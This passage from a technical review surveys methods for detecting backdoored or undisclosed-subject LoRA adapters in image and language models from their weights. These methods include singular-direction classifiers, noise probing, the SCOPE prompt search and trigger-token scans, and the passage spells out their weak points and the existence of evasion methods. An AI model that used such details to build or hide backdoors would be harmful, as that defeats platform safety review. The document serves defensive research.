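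Here ‖R‖ is the remainder's largest singular value, which must be smaller than τ. If ‖R‖ is a fifth of τ, sin θ is at most 0.25 and the computed direction is off by no more than about 14 degrees. If ‖R‖ is half of τ, the limit on sin θ is 1, which doesn't restrict the angle at all.

If a hidden subject's direction is at right angles to that of a stronger advertised subject, the leading left direction, u₁, represents only the advertised subject and does not reveal the backdoor. Keeping the top three left directions would help if the hidden subject's direction ranked second or third.

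In the experiments, the left side was much more informative about the subject than the right side. On the study's main benchmark, u₁ had an AUROC of 0.979 and the leading right direction had 0.822, and using both was no better than using u₁ alone. Replacing the training captions with random ones barely changed u₁'s AUROC, which was 1.00 with random captions and 0.99 with real ones. This supports the idea that prompt wording mainly affects the right side of the matrix.

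### Seven categories of harmless adapters

The main benchmark has 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, each trained on a single subject. Africa and colleagues varied the rank, learning rate and optimiser at random, so that a classifier couldn't succeed by recognising one training recipe. They used five-fold cross-validation, training the classifier on four-fifths of the adapters, testing it on the rest, and repeating until every adapter had been in a test set.

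| Category | Adapters | AUROC against all other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Faces grouped by apparent age | 300 | 0.998 |
| Genera of living things | 300 | 0.984 |
| Birds | 100 | 0.945 |
| Scenes | 100 | 0.963 |
| Objects | 100 | 0.989 |
| Textures | 47 | 0.951 |
| Land cover | 10 | 1.000 |

The AUROC averaged over the categories (macro AUROC) was 0.976. When the classifier had to choose one category for each adapter, its accuracy averaged over the categories was 76%, compared with 14% for guessing. AUROC can be high even when accuracy is lower because it only requires bird adapters, for example, to score higher for "bird" than other adapters do. A bird adapter can do so and still score slightly higher for "scene" than for "bird". The classifier mostly confused categories of natural images that look alike.

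The benchmark may be easier than it looks, because a classifier given only the eight largest singular values from each layer, without any directions, still had an AUROC of 0.959. The categories therefore differ in how strongly training changed the weights as well as in the direction of the change.

Each category also comes from its own image collection, so a classifier could partly be recognising the collection. Africa and colleagues checked this with birds, which appear in two collections. A bird detector trained on one collection and tested on the other had an AUROC of 0.77 in one direction and 0.85 in the other, compared with 0.957 when the training set included both. The detector does recognise birds, but the drop suggests that some of the benchmark score depends on the collection.

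The researchers also tried to predict the training recipe from u₁ and did no better than chance. The AUROC was 0.51 for rank, 0.55 for learning rate and 0.43 for the optimiser.

### Apparent age and proxy supervision

The 0.998 for faces in the table measures how well the classifier distinguishes portrait adapters from bird, texture and other adapters. A separate test distinguishes three age groups (adult, youth and child) and had a macro AUROC of 0.993. Because all three classes come from the same collection of faces, differences between image collections can't explain this result.

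Africa and colleagues call their approach proxy supervision. A safety team trains harmless adapters that differ in a permissible attribute, such as age, and uses the resulting detector to prioritise uploads for review. The gap between proxy and target is large, because the illegal material combines children with sexual content, while the study tests only whether the weights reveal the apparent age of the people an adapter depicts.

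To test how far a detector generalises along the age axis, the researchers trained 270 adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces, in proportions from 10% to 90%. They then applied the detector trained only on adapters whose training faces were all adult or all child. Its estimated probability of "child" rose steadily with the share of child faces and passed 50% when that share was about 55%.

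A useful detector should also avoid confident predictions on adapters unrelated to age. When Africa and colleagues applied the three-way age detector to 627 adapters for birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover, the highest probability it gave any age group averaged 0.367, barely above the 0.333 of an even split. No adapter's highest probability exceeded 0.7, their threshold for a confident error.

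The detector's confidence was almost as low on 100 adapters trained on pictures of people, for which its highest probability averaged 0.40. Africa and colleagues count this as a success, because these adapters have no age label. But the people in the pictures presumably look a certain age, and a detector that had learned to recognise age in general might be expected to classify many of these adapters as "adult" with high confidence. Its low confidence could mean that it works well only on adapters resembling its training set. If so, the absence of false alarms on unrelated adapters is less reassuring, because the detector might also fail to flag an upload that it should.

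### Probing the network with noise

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, proposed another way to classify adapters without looking at images. Their method, Gaussian probing, loads the adapter into the base model, starts from random noise and records the activations inside the network during denoising. It then averages them:

Φ = (1/mT) · Σⱼ Σ_t H_t(νⱼ)

where νⱼ is one of m random noise samples and H_t(νⱼ) is the activation of a chosen layer at step t of T. A linear classifier takes Φ as its input. With 1,024 noise samples and 30 steps, each adapter requires 30,720 evaluations of the network, though a graphics card can process many at once. Nobody decodes the result into a picture. u₁ avoids even the question of whether an undecoded run counts as generation, because it never runs the model.

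Suriyakumar and colleagues wanted a method that responds to an adapter's content instead of incidental features of its training. They collected SDXL adapters from the sharing site CivitAI and found that those for adult content tended to have a higher rank and more training steps. A classifier that saw only the size of the change in each layer worked about as well as one that saw a compressed version of the weights. When they gave every layer's change the same size, the AUROC of the compressed-weight classifier fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while that of Gaussian probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943. u₁ contains no information about size, and its AUROC stayed at 0.992 when Africa and colleagues equalised the layer changes in their age adapters in the same way.

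Africa and colleagues compared u₁ with their own version of Gaussian probing on harmless adapters.

| Test | u₁ | Gaussian probing | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent age (three groups) | 0.993 | 0.967 | – |
| Genus | 0.987 | 0.860 | – |
| Seven categories | 0.976 | 0.986 | 0.993–0.995 |

The two methods make different mistakes. Gaussian probing was better on birds, scenes and textures, while u₁ was better on age, genus, objects and land cover. On the 860 adapters with both measurements, accuracy averaged over the categories was 74% for u₁ and 82% for Gaussian probing, and combining them raised it to between 88% and 90%. This gain is larger than one would expect from the AUROCs, and a platform with spare graphics cards would benefit from running both.

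Gaussian probing may work better than this comparison suggests. Africa and colleagues recorded activations only from the middle block of the U-Net. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that no single layer was best on every measure, and they got better results by combining several layers.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also tested Gaussian probing on 126 real adapters from the illegal category, which authorised organisations held. They did not handle any of the underlying images, and the method classified every adapter correctly. The smallest group, for Stable Diffusion 1.5, had only 18 adapters, so a true miss rate of up to about 15% is still plausible for that model. The classifier was trained on other adapters of the same kind, so this result does not show whether a detector trained only on harmless proxies would work.

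Neither team reports testing Gaussian probing on content hidden behind a trigger. Africa and colleagues ran it with an empty prompt, and without the trigger, a backdoor in the cross-attention layers might barely affect the activations.

### Age hidden behind "sks person"

The backdoor experiment used 120 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Half learned to generate faces of a certain apparent age without a trigger. The other half did so only when the prompt contained "sks person". Their training also included harmless regularisation images, which preserve an adapter's normal behaviour when the trigger is absent.

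| Adapters | Class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Age learned openly | Average of three | 1.00 |
| Age hidden behind the trigger | Average of three | 0.83 |
| Age hidden behind the trigger | Child | 0.96 |
| Age hidden behind the trigger | Youth | 0.68 |

These figures imply an AUROC of about 0.85 for adults. Africa and colleagues consider the pattern favourable because the child class, which matters most for safety, is still the easiest to recognise.

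The UK AI Security Institute describes the AUROC of 0.83 for hidden age as far above "the 0.33 chance floor", but 0.33 is the accuracy expected from guessing among three equally common classes. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the result is still well above chance, but by 0.33 rather than 0.50. The youth score of 0.68 is closer to 0.5 than to the 1.00 for openly learned age.

The sample is also small. If each age group had 20 hidden adapters, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.53 to 0.83 for the youth score and 0.90 to 1.00 for the child score. The finding for children is therefore fairly solid, but the signal for youths could be too weak to use.

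Africa and colleagues report the 0.83 result "within the backdoor arm", and their default procedure is five-fold cross-validation. So the classifier most likely learned from 48 hidden adapters with known ages before they tested it on the other 12. They report no test of whether a classifier trained on open adapters can recognise age in hidden ones.

The experiment thus shows that the weights of a backdoored adapter contain information about its payload, but not that a detector trained on ordinary, open proxies would find it in a suspicious upload. Hiding the age behind a trigger may shift u₁ enough that the decision boundary learned from open proxies fails. A platform could train on hidden proxies of its own, but it would have to guess how the people it wants to catch build their adapters.

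Such a platform would also need to know which uploads to treat as hidden. In the study, a classifier on u₁ separated the 60 hidden adapters from the 60 open ones perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but it may have detected the hidden adapters' regularisation images rather than their hidden triggers. The open adapters were trained without these extra images, and u₁ is good at identifying training content. Telling the two explanations apart would take a third group of adapters, with regularisation images but no hidden trigger. Without that comparison, a detector based on this result might flag every adapter trained with regularisation, a normal part of DreamBooth, including adapters with no hidden trigger.

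All the evidence on triggers comes from this one string and one kind of payload. Africa and colleagues also list 240 adapters with a species hidden behind a trigger, but report no results for them. In theory u₁ should work equally well for a style phrase, since the trigger affects only *a*, but they did not test one.

In a related experiment without a trigger, Africa and colleagues mixed faces into the training images of adapters for other subjects and tested whether u₁ could distinguish these adapters from pure ones. The AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.88 when only 5% to 10% of the images were faces, and the separation was perfect when half were. A minority subject can therefore affect the leading direction even if it doesn't determine it.

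### Finer detail with W2T

*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026), an independent study that did not test backdoors, provides evidence that weights reveal more than broad categories. The researchers trained 10,177 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, each on 21 pictures of one celebrity, and predicted 40 attributes of that person, such as grey hair or narrow eyes, from the adapter's weights. They trained another 11,788 adapters, each on a single bird photograph, and predicted 312 attributes of the bird.

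W2T passes every component of the singular value decomposition, each with its left direction, right direction and strength, to a small transformer. The macro AUROC was 89.6% for the celebrities and 73.7% for the birds. The bird result is still striking because each bird adapter was trained on only one picture.

Han and colleagues also show why a detector should start from ΔW and not from the matrices A and B in the file. For any invertible r by r matrix G,

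(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

so doubling B and halving A, for instance, changes every number in the file but nothing about what the adapter does. Three standard neural networks that received A and B directly had AUROCs between 49% and 61% on the celebrity adapters. GLNet, an existing network whose design allows for this ambiguity, reached 89.5%, almost the same as W2T. The singular value decomposition removes the ambiguity before the classifier sees anything. Using the same QR shortcut as Africa and colleagues, Han and colleagues computed it in 0.8 milliseconds per matrix instead of 73.

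Some of W2T's results look better than they are. Its accuracy on "wearing necklace" was 96%, well above that of classifiers that see the photographs. But Han and colleagues labeled a person as wearing a necklace only if most of that person's pictures showed one, so a classifier that always answered "no" would probably score well too. They present the comparison with image classifiers only as context.

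### Categories and models fixed in advance

A detector based on u₁ works only for the base model it was trained on. The input is a list of 83,200 numbers for SDXL and 58,368 for FLUX.1-schnell, so a classifier for Stable Diffusion 1.5 can't accept either. Africa and colleagues trained separate detectors for SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell and got macro AUROCs of 0.997 and 1.000 on the seven categories, and 0.987 and 0.978 on age. Closely related models may share a detector. When Han and colleagues applied their celebrity classifier to adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, its AUROC was 89.2%, compared with 89.3% for one trained on that model.

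The method does not cover changes to the text encoder, but results from Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that the encoder is worth examining too. In their tests with adult content on Stable Diffusion 1.5, detection from U-Net activations alone missed adapters that changed only the text encoder. Using activations from both networks raised the true positive rate by 28 percentage points over using the better network alone.

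Noise and reduced numerical precision hardly affected u₁. Random noise as large as the weights lowered the AUROC for age only from 0.992 to 0.985. However, Africa and colleagues found two moderately effective evasion methods and withheld the details to avoid helping anyone use them.

The method does not recover the trigger string. A moderator can learn from it that an adapter probably depicts children, but not whether it depicts anything illegal. The result is a reason to look more closely, and a token scan could supply candidate trigger words for an investigator with the legal authority to try them.

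The detector also recognises only the categories it was trained on. Africa and colleagues tried to do without labels by flagging any adapter whose u₁ looked unlike the rest. This worked for textures (AUROC 0.96) and scenes (0.92), but was no better than guessing for age (0.49). Portrait adapters evidently don't stand out, so finding them requires labelled examples. Qiu and colleagues raise the same objection to any method that checks for a predefined concept, because a moderator who doesn't know the hidden concept doesn't know what to check for.

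## Searching for a prompt that reveals the hidden concept with SCOPE

A moderator who can't name the hidden concept can search for it with SCOPE, which Qiu and colleagues published in October 2026. SCOPE uses an adapter's weights to find promising prompts, then generates images from the best ones. It returns a carrier prompt, which doesn't have to contain the trigger, along with the images that prompt produces, so a person can look at them.

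One of their main concerns is likenesses of real people. They cite a survey of 221,304 files on CivitAI that flagged 15% as targeting real individuals.

### Earlier searches

Sharma, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Activation Keys in the Dark*, had already searched for activation keys, the strings that trigger what an adapter has learned. Three of SCOPE's four authors also worked on that paper. According to Liu and Zhang, the earlier method takes a lot of computation because it generates images repeatedly during the search, and it was designed to discover hidden concepts rather than detect backdoors. Qiu and colleagues did not include it in their comparisons, so it is unclear how much computation SCOPE saves.

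*What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a different method, PAIA, which determines whether a fine-tuned model has learned a concept that the moderator names in advance. It compares how the fine-tuned and base models behave late in denoising, and needs neither a carefully chosen prompt nor a finished image.

### Three signs of a revealing prompt

Qiu and colleagues look for a prompt with three properties:

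- **Output coherence:** the adapter's images for the prompt resemble one another.
- **Distinctiveness:** they differ from the base model's images.
- **Alignment:** the prompt's text vectors point along the adapter's leading input directions.

Coherence isn't enough by itself, because "a red apple" gives similar pictures with almost any model. Adding distinctiveness still leaves false leads, since fine-tuning also changes things its maker did not intend. An adapter trained on one actor may alter everybody's face, for example. Alignment is meant to favour the intended subject over such side effects. The ideal prompt p maximises a weighted sum of the three:

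α · Coh(p) + β · Dist(p) + γ · Align(p)

SCOPE searches by alignment alone instead of maximising this sum directly, because alignment requires only the weights and the text vectors. Measuring coherence and distinctiveness requires generating images for each prompt, so SCOPE measures them only for a shortlist.

### The alignment score

For each weight matrix that it examines, SCOPE takes the two leading input directions, v₁ and v₂. It rescales a token's text vector to length one, written ĥ, and computes

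g = (v₁ᵀĥ)² · (v₂ᵀĥ)²

A token with overlaps of 0.6 and 0.5 scores 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09. One with overlaps of 0.9 and 0.1 scores only 0.008, although the adapter may respond to it more strongly. Qiu and colleagues chose a product because they wanted tokens that match both directions. A token that points exactly along v₁ scores zero, which could be a weakness for an adapter that has learned a single cue. However, their average results were only slightly worse with one or four directions than with two.

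SCOPE examines matrices whose inputs come from the text alone. They form three groups: the text encoder, the cross-attention keys and values in the half of the U-Net that shrinks the picture, and those in the half that enlarges it again. A full prompt contains three words or phrases for each group, nine in all. The score of the whole prompt is

Align(p) = (1/9) · Σₐ R(a | p)

where R(a | p) is the response to the word or phrase a within that prompt. To get R, SCOPE takes the highest g among a's tokens in each matrix and averages over the matrices in a's group. It has to recompute R for every new prompt because text vectors depend on context.

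### Building the prompts

The tokenizer splits some names into pieces, so searching the vocabulary one entry at a time would miss them. SCOPE joins two or three promising pieces into a word and keeps the word if it scores at least as well as its best piece alone. It also considers ordinary vocabulary words and 3,000 common two-word phrases from a public collection of prompts. For each group, it builds a pool of the 30 best words and 20 best phrases.

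Three pools of 50 allow more than 10¹⁵ ordered prompts, far too many to try. SCOPE uses an evolutionary search, which treats prompts as a population and breeds the best ones:

1. It starts with 48 prompts drawn from the pools, mostly from the higher-ranked entries.
2. It scores every prompt by alignment and picks parents by taking the best of three at random.
3. It creates new prompts by mixing the parents' words and occasionally replacing one.
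4. It repeats this for 100 generations, and every third generation also tries all the possible replacements for each word in up to four of the best prompts.

Such a search can easily fill up with tiny variations on one good prompt. To prevent this, SCOPE treats nine-part prompts that share at least six parts as a family and considers only the best member of each family when selecting parents. It runs the search three times, then merges the best prompts, some variants from other families, and some shortened versions into a shortlist.

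### Checking the shortlist with images

SCOPE generates five images from each shortlisted prompt with the adapter and five without it, using the same starting noise for both sets. It measures the similarity between two images by the cosine between their CLIP image embeddings.

It first discards any prompt whose images are less alike with the adapter than without it. A fixed cut-off wouldn't work well here, because pictures of one face naturally vary less than pictures in one painting style. SCOPE then ranks the remaining prompts by

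Score(p) = Con(p) + 0.5 · Dist(p)

The consensus Con(p) is the average similarity between the adapter's images for p and its images for the other remaining prompts. Dist(p) is one minus the average similarity between the adapter's images for p and the base model's images for all the remaining prompts.

Suppose one prompt has a consensus of 0.8 and a distinctiveness of 0.5, while another, which produces a picture unlike any of the others, has a consensus of 0.5 and a distinctiveness of 0.9. SCOPE gives distinctiveness half the weight of consensus, so the prompts score 1.05 and 0.95, and SCOPE returns the first. With equal weights, they would score 1.3 and 1.4, and SCOPE would return the second.

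### What the search costs

Qiu and colleagues ran SCOPE on Nvidia A40 graphics cards but did not measure how long it took. Their settings give a rough idea of the computation required. Three runs of 100 generations with 48 prompts each make 14,400 prompts, and trying replacement words could add more than 300,000. All of these must pass through the text encoder, but not through the much slower image network. Building words from pieces adds further work.

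The shortlist rules allow at most 48 prompts, or 480 images at ten per prompt. That probably takes tens of minutes on one GPU for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and longer for SDXL. SCOPE is much slower than TokenScanner's vocabulary scan, which takes a few seconds at most. It seems better suited to adapters that a platform already has reason to examine than to every upload.

### Target-concept discrepancy

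To find out whether a carrier prompt really reveals the hidden subject, Qiu and colleagues compare its images with reference images of that subject. They generate the references using the adapter and its true trigger prompt, and SCOPE has no access to them. If yᵢ is the vector of the i-th of n carrier images, and μ is the average of the reference vectors rescaled to length one, the target-concept discrepancy is

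Δ = 1 − (1/n) · Σᵢ yᵢᵀμ

SCOPE uses ten carrier images and ten references. Lower scores are better, but even the true trigger would not normally score zero, because pictures of the same person differ in pose, clothes and background. For example, if every pair of pictures of the subject has a cosine similarity of 0.8, the true trigger scores about 0.12.

Qiu and colleagues count a concept as revealed if the discrepancy is at most 0.3, which corresponds to an average cosine of at least 0.7. They fixed this threshold in advance and tested it by comparing each adapter's carrier images with its true subject and with one other subject. SCOPE's precision and recall were both 98.0%, which is consistent with a test of 51 adapters in which it missed one true subject and accepted one wrong one. PAIA, which received images of the concept, found every true subject but accepted five wrong ones. Using one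 wrong subject per adapter makes the test fairly easy, because the hardest subjects to reject are those who look like the true one.

The discrepancy measures SCOPE's performance in experiments where the researchers already know the hidden concept. A moderator has no reference images, so they can't check whether the carrier's discrepancy is below 0.3 and have to judge the pictures by eye. SCOPE also returns its best remaining prompt whether or not the adapter hides anything, so it doesn't classify adapters and has no false positive rate.

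### Results on readable triggers

The full benchmark contains 164 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. Forty-eight come from public sharing sites, and Qiu and colleagues trained the other 116. The subjects are real people, invented people, anime characters and artistic styles.

For the main comparison, Qiu and colleagues used adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with readable triggers, such as the subject's name. They adapted four methods that look for differences between two models. DriftScope ranks tokens by how much their meaning has shifted, CompCon searches for prompts on which the models diverge, VisDiff describes the differences between two sets of images, and DPO-Diff-EPO optimises a prompt to make the outputs differ. A fifth method, PEZ, is given pictures of the hidden subject and builds a prompt to match them, without access to the adapter.

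| Method | Mean discrepancy | Anime characters | Real people | Invented people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.078 | 0.178 |
| PEZ (given pictures) | 0.183 | 0.190 | 0.171 | 0.196 |
| VisDiff | 0.383 | 0.393 | 0.396 | 0.333 |
| DriftScope | 0.435 | 0.416 | 0.451 | 0.437 |
| CompCon | 0.475 | 0.404 | 0.543 | 0.462 |
| DPO-Diff-EPO | 0.509 | 0.490 | 0.552 | 0.449 |

SCOPE beats the four difference-finding methods, which is not very surprising because they were made for other purposes. The comparison with PEZ is more informative, because SCOPE got closer to the hidden subject using the weights than PEZ did using pictures of the subject.

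The base model may account for part of the result for real people. For the Brad Pitt adapter, SCOPE's best prompt contained words such as "bradldpitt" and "braddepitt". A base model trained on many photographs of Pitt might draw him from such a prompt without any adapter. Elise Rowan is invented, so the base model was not trained on photographs of her, and her pictures must come from the adapter. The result of 0.178 for invented people therefore better indicates how well SCOPE handles an unknown face.

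Artistic styles were harder. Their mean discrepancy was 0.264 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.249 on SDXL, not far below the threshold. For a watercolour adapter, the best prompt combined "watercolour" with several mentions of forests.

Qiu and colleagues also changed or removed parts of SCOPE to find out which ones matter.

| Version of SCOPE | Mean discrepancy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.114 |
| No joining of word pieces | 0.122 |
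| No image stage | 0.130 |
| Image stage without consensus | 0.208 |
| Two random directions instead of the leading two | 0.334 |
| No search guided by the weights | 0.393 |
| The two weakest directions instead of the leading two | 0.398 |

Most of the method's success evidently comes from the weights. Adding images improves the result only a little, and ranking them without the consensus term gives worse results than using no images, probably because distinctiveness alone favors strange pictures.

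This is useful where generating the payload would be illegal, because a moderator could stop after the search and read the shortlisted prompts. In the Brad Pitt case, those prompts would be enough to identify the subject. Reading them would help much less if the best prompts contained only vague or meaningless words.

### The opaque-trigger test

Someone who wants to hide a subject is unlikely to use its name as the trigger. Qiu and colleagues therefore trained pairs of adapters on the same images, with the same settings and with captions that differed only in the trigger. In each pair, one trigger was a readable name and the other was a meaningless string of letters and digits. They trained a pair for each of 19 real and 10 invented people on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, for a total of 58 pairs.

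| Base model | Subjects | Readable trigger | Meaningless trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Real people | 0.078 | 0.224 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Invented people | 0.178 | 0.292 |
| SDXL | Real people | 0.111 | 0.204 |
| SDXL | Invented people | 0.212 | 0.358 |
| Both | All | 0.129 | 0.252 |

The mean discrepancy nearly doubled, from 0.129 to 0.252, but stayed below 0.3. SCOPE builds its composite words only from alphabetic pieces, so it can't assemble a word that mixes letters and digits. It must have gotten this close to the subjects mostly with other words, so a payload can be exposed without finding the trigger.

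Results varied considerably around the overall mean. Invented people on SDXL, the hardest case, averaged above the threshold. Qiu and colleagues report only means for this test, so we don't know for how many of the 58 adapters with meaningless triggers SCOPE revealed the subject. A discrepancy of about 0.25 might also mean that the carrier produces a similar-looking person instead of the right one. Their test with wrong subjects doesn't rule this out for meaningless triggers because it covered only readable ones.

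Other words probably work because of how these adapters were trained. Every caption began with the trigger and a class word, such as "woman", so the class word appeared as often as the trigger. All the training pictures showed the subject, and nothing taught the adapter to draw other women when the trigger was absent. Backdoor training does teach this, for example through the regularisation images in the "sks person" adapters of Africa and colleagues. The opaque-trigger test is therefore good evidence that SCOPE can find an undisclosed main subject, but weaker evidence that it can find a backdoor.

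Qiu and colleagues also tested adapters whose maker had tried to weaken the signal SCOPE uses. SCOPE exposed the subject in nearly all the adapters that could still generate it.

### A payload behind an innocent main subject

SCOPE looks for what Qiu and colleagues call the dominant hidden concept, the one that the adapter's maker mainly trained it to generate. A backdoored adapter may have an innocent dominant concept, such as a car that its download page advertises. Qiu and colleagues report no test on such an adapter. They warn that adapters with several comparably strong concepts may need repeated or broader searches, and that failing to find a carrier prompt does not show that an adapter is harmless.

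The consensus term is the most obvious obstacle. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 prompts remain after the coherence filter, and that with the adapter 17 produce the advertised car and three produce the payload. Two of the adapter's pictures have a similarity of 0.9 if they show the same content and 0.5 if they don't. The base model draws an ordinary car for every prompt, with a similarity of 0.7 to the adapter's car and 0.5 to the payload.

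| Prompts | Consensus | Distinctiveness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce the advertised car | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Produce the payload | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

SCOPE returns a car, even though it has already generated 15 pictures of the payload, because the term that removes strange pictures in ordinary adapters also removes the payload pictures.

But the payload won't necessarily be in the minority. In tests on MasqLoRA, whose adapters combine an advertised subject or style with a hidden payload, Liu and Zhang's scanner flagged all 240 adapters and put a trigger token among its top five candidates for all but one. Their score differs from SCOPE's, but both depend on how the weights respond to text, so the trigger word would have a good chance of entering SCOPE's pools. If the evolutionary search then put "cool" next to "car" in most of the shortlisted prompts, the payload would be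 the consensus and SCOPE would return it. Whether SCOPE returns the payload or the advertised subject probably depends on how strongly the adapter learned each, and this would be easy to test with existing backdoored adapters.

In the meantime, a reviewer could look at all the shortlisted images instead of only the top-ranked ones. Grouping them by similarity would put the images from the example's three payload prompts in a small group of their own, without generating any more images. This helps only if at least one shortlisted prompt triggers the backdoor. If the payload lies outside the two leading input directions, nothing in particular steers the search toward such a prompt.

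A moderator who suspects a specific payload might do better with PAIA, which tests whether a model has learned a given concept and doesn't require that concept to be dominant. PAIA would still have to detect a concept that the model draws only when the trigger is present.

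## Weight readers for language models and what carries over to image models

Several methods for finding backdoors in language models from their weights seem to be untested on image models. Some flag a suspicious adapter from a few summary statistics, some identify the trigger, and some make the fine-tuned model describe in words what it has learned. LoRA works the same way in both kinds of network, so the singular directions of ΔW have the same meaning. The main differences are in how the prompt enters the network and what the network outputs.

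### Flagging adapters from summary statistics

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reason that linking one trigger to one response is a simple task, so a backdoor should depend mostly on one singular direction, while an ordinary adapter spreads its change over several. Their classifier uses 20 numbers: five statistics for each of the query, key, value and output matrices in one layer.

| Statistic | What it measures | AUROC when used alone |
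|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | Strength of the leading direction | 0.62–0.65 |
| Frobenius norm | Overall size of the change | 0.57–0.61 |
| Concentration | Share of the leading direction in the total | 0.75–0.83 |
| Entropy | How evenly the strengths are spread | 0.75–0.82 |
| Kurtosis | Whether a few entries of ΔW are unusually large | 0.79–0.98 |

The ranges cover three base models, with the AUROC averaged over the four matrices. Some statistics were higher for backdoored adapters in one model and lower in another, so the researchers reversed the scores wherever this raised the AUROC. Random guessing would therefore get an AUROC slightly above 0.5.

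Concentration and entropy both use the shares πⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σ_r). Concentration is π₁, and entropy is

H = −(π₁ ln π₁ + … + π_r ln π_r)

With singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1, the concentration is 0.7 and the entropy is 0.94. With four equal values, they are 0.25 and 1.39. Multiplying the whole adapter by a constant changes neither number.

For each base model (Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, with two to three billion parameters), the researchers trained the classifier on 400 benign and 100 backdoored adapters and tested it on another 50 of each. It classified all 300 test adapters correctly. With 50 backdoored test adapters per model, the true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as about 6%. A bigger weakness is that the backdoored test adapters had the same two triggers as those used in training, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", so the perfect score is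 little evidence that the classifier would detect backdoors with other triggers.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared the average statistics of 2,104 adapters and found that similarity depended more on the base model than on whether the adapters were backdoored. Mean cosine similarity was 0.32 between adapters for the same model and −0.15 between adapters for different models. Across models, two backdoored or two benign adapters were more alike than a mixed pair. These two means combine benign and backdoored adapters, so they don't show how similar the backdoored ones were to one another, but they suggest that a defender needs a new set of labelled examples for every base model.

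This approach may carry over poorly to image adapters. The benign language adapters were trained on broad tasks such as following instructions or writing code, but a harmless image adapter often learns just one face or one painting style, so its weight change could be as concentrated as a backdoor's. Africa and colleagues distinguished adapters for different subjects using only their singular values, so an unusual value may reflect only an unusual subject.

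Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also tried to read the payload from the leading output direction in one layer of Llama by comparing that direction with the model's output vocabulary. They checked whether the top 20 tokens included "HACK", which is part of the payload, or a related token. No benign adapter had one there. In backdoored adapters, the token's average rank was 4.75 when 5% of the training examples were poisoned, 9.59 at 3%, and 20.35 at 1%, counting a missing token as rank 21. This method doesn't work on image networks because they have no output vocabulary.

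### Naming the trigger without running the suspect model

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) ranks every token in a language model's vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to it. TokenScanner ranks tokens by a similar quantity, but Khilar adds a correction for tokens that score highly in every fine-tuned model.

The test models answer questions about capital cities and should correct users who suggest a wrong answer. If the prompt starts with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", a backdoored model instead agrees with whatever the user suggests. Khilar also trained each model on decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", that share a word with the trigger but don't stop the model from correcting users. A method that only detects unusual prefixes might return a decoy.

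The scan first subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from those of the suspect. Calling this difference D, the raw score of token k in one part of a layer is

s(k) = average over matrices of ‖D · x(k)‖

where x(k) is the vector that token k has become by the time it reaches that layer. The token's original vector is the right input only for the first layer, because each layer alters it. Khilar therefore runs the trusted base model on every token after five neutral sentence openings, such as "In the year", and records the average vector at each layer. This takes less than 15 minutes for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the results can serve for every later suspect. The suspect itself never runs.

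Raw scores are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of a given base model tends to amplify the same directions. In two unrelated clean models, the raw scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore takes five more clean models, calculates the scores for the difference between each of the ten possible pairs, and uses their mean and standard deviation to standardise the suspect's score:

z(k) = (s(k) − mean of clean scores for k) / (standard deviation of clean scores for k)

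Suppose, with invented numbers, that one token scores 9.0 in the suspect model and averages 8.5 in the clean pairs, with a standard deviation of 1, so its z is 0.5. If "ledger" scores 4.0 and averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, its z is 5, and it ranks first despite its lower raw score. On three models where Khilar tried both scores, the standardised score found the trigger in all three and the raw score in none.

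The scan covers the attention and feed-forward parts of five early layers and scores each token by its highest z across those parts. It then returns the top token that consists of at least three letters. For "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger", which ranked first of 49,152 tokens.

### Fixing the rule in advance

A researcher who knows the trigger can keep changing the layers, the filter or the method of combining scores until the right token ranks first. Such a success is weak evidence that the method would find an unknown trigger. TokenScanner's fix for "pass=9071" has this problem.

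Khilar developed the method on 23 trigger designs and wrote down the complete procedure before applying it to new designs. In the main test, it returned an exact trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Synonyms and decoys did not count. The method also found the trigger in all six backdoored versions of a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left these out of the total because that model had learned the underlying task poorly.

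The 14 models contain only six different trigger phrases, because Khilar trained two or three models for each. The GPT-2-medium phrases were also used in earlier experiments that led to the choice of layers. Therefore, only the eight SmolLM2 results, from four phrases, are a fresh test of the whole procedure. These eight results are still much better evidence than a score from the designs used to develop the procedure.

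All the test triggers were odd two-word phrases, and Khilar expects the method to be weakest on common words. TokenScanner's lower rankings for common keywords and adjectives are consistent with this. Both methods also have trouble separating a trigger from its neighbours. In Khilar's experiments, the closest competitors were often variants of the trigger's own words, such as "Protocol" for "protocol".

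Khilar later built backdoors to escape the scan. Some escaped it every time and worked as well as ordinary backdoors. Finding a trigger is still useful evidence, but finding none does not clear a model whose maker may have known about the method.

It is also unclear how well the method would work on larger models, since none in the main test had more than half a billion parameters. Khilar cites a study by Lelle in which the AUROC of a different weight-based detector fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. Khilar's point of comparison is a method by Bullwinkel and colleagues that runs the suspect model. It detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives. The two methods have not been tested on the same models, so we can't tell how much accuracy a defender gives up by not running the suspect model.

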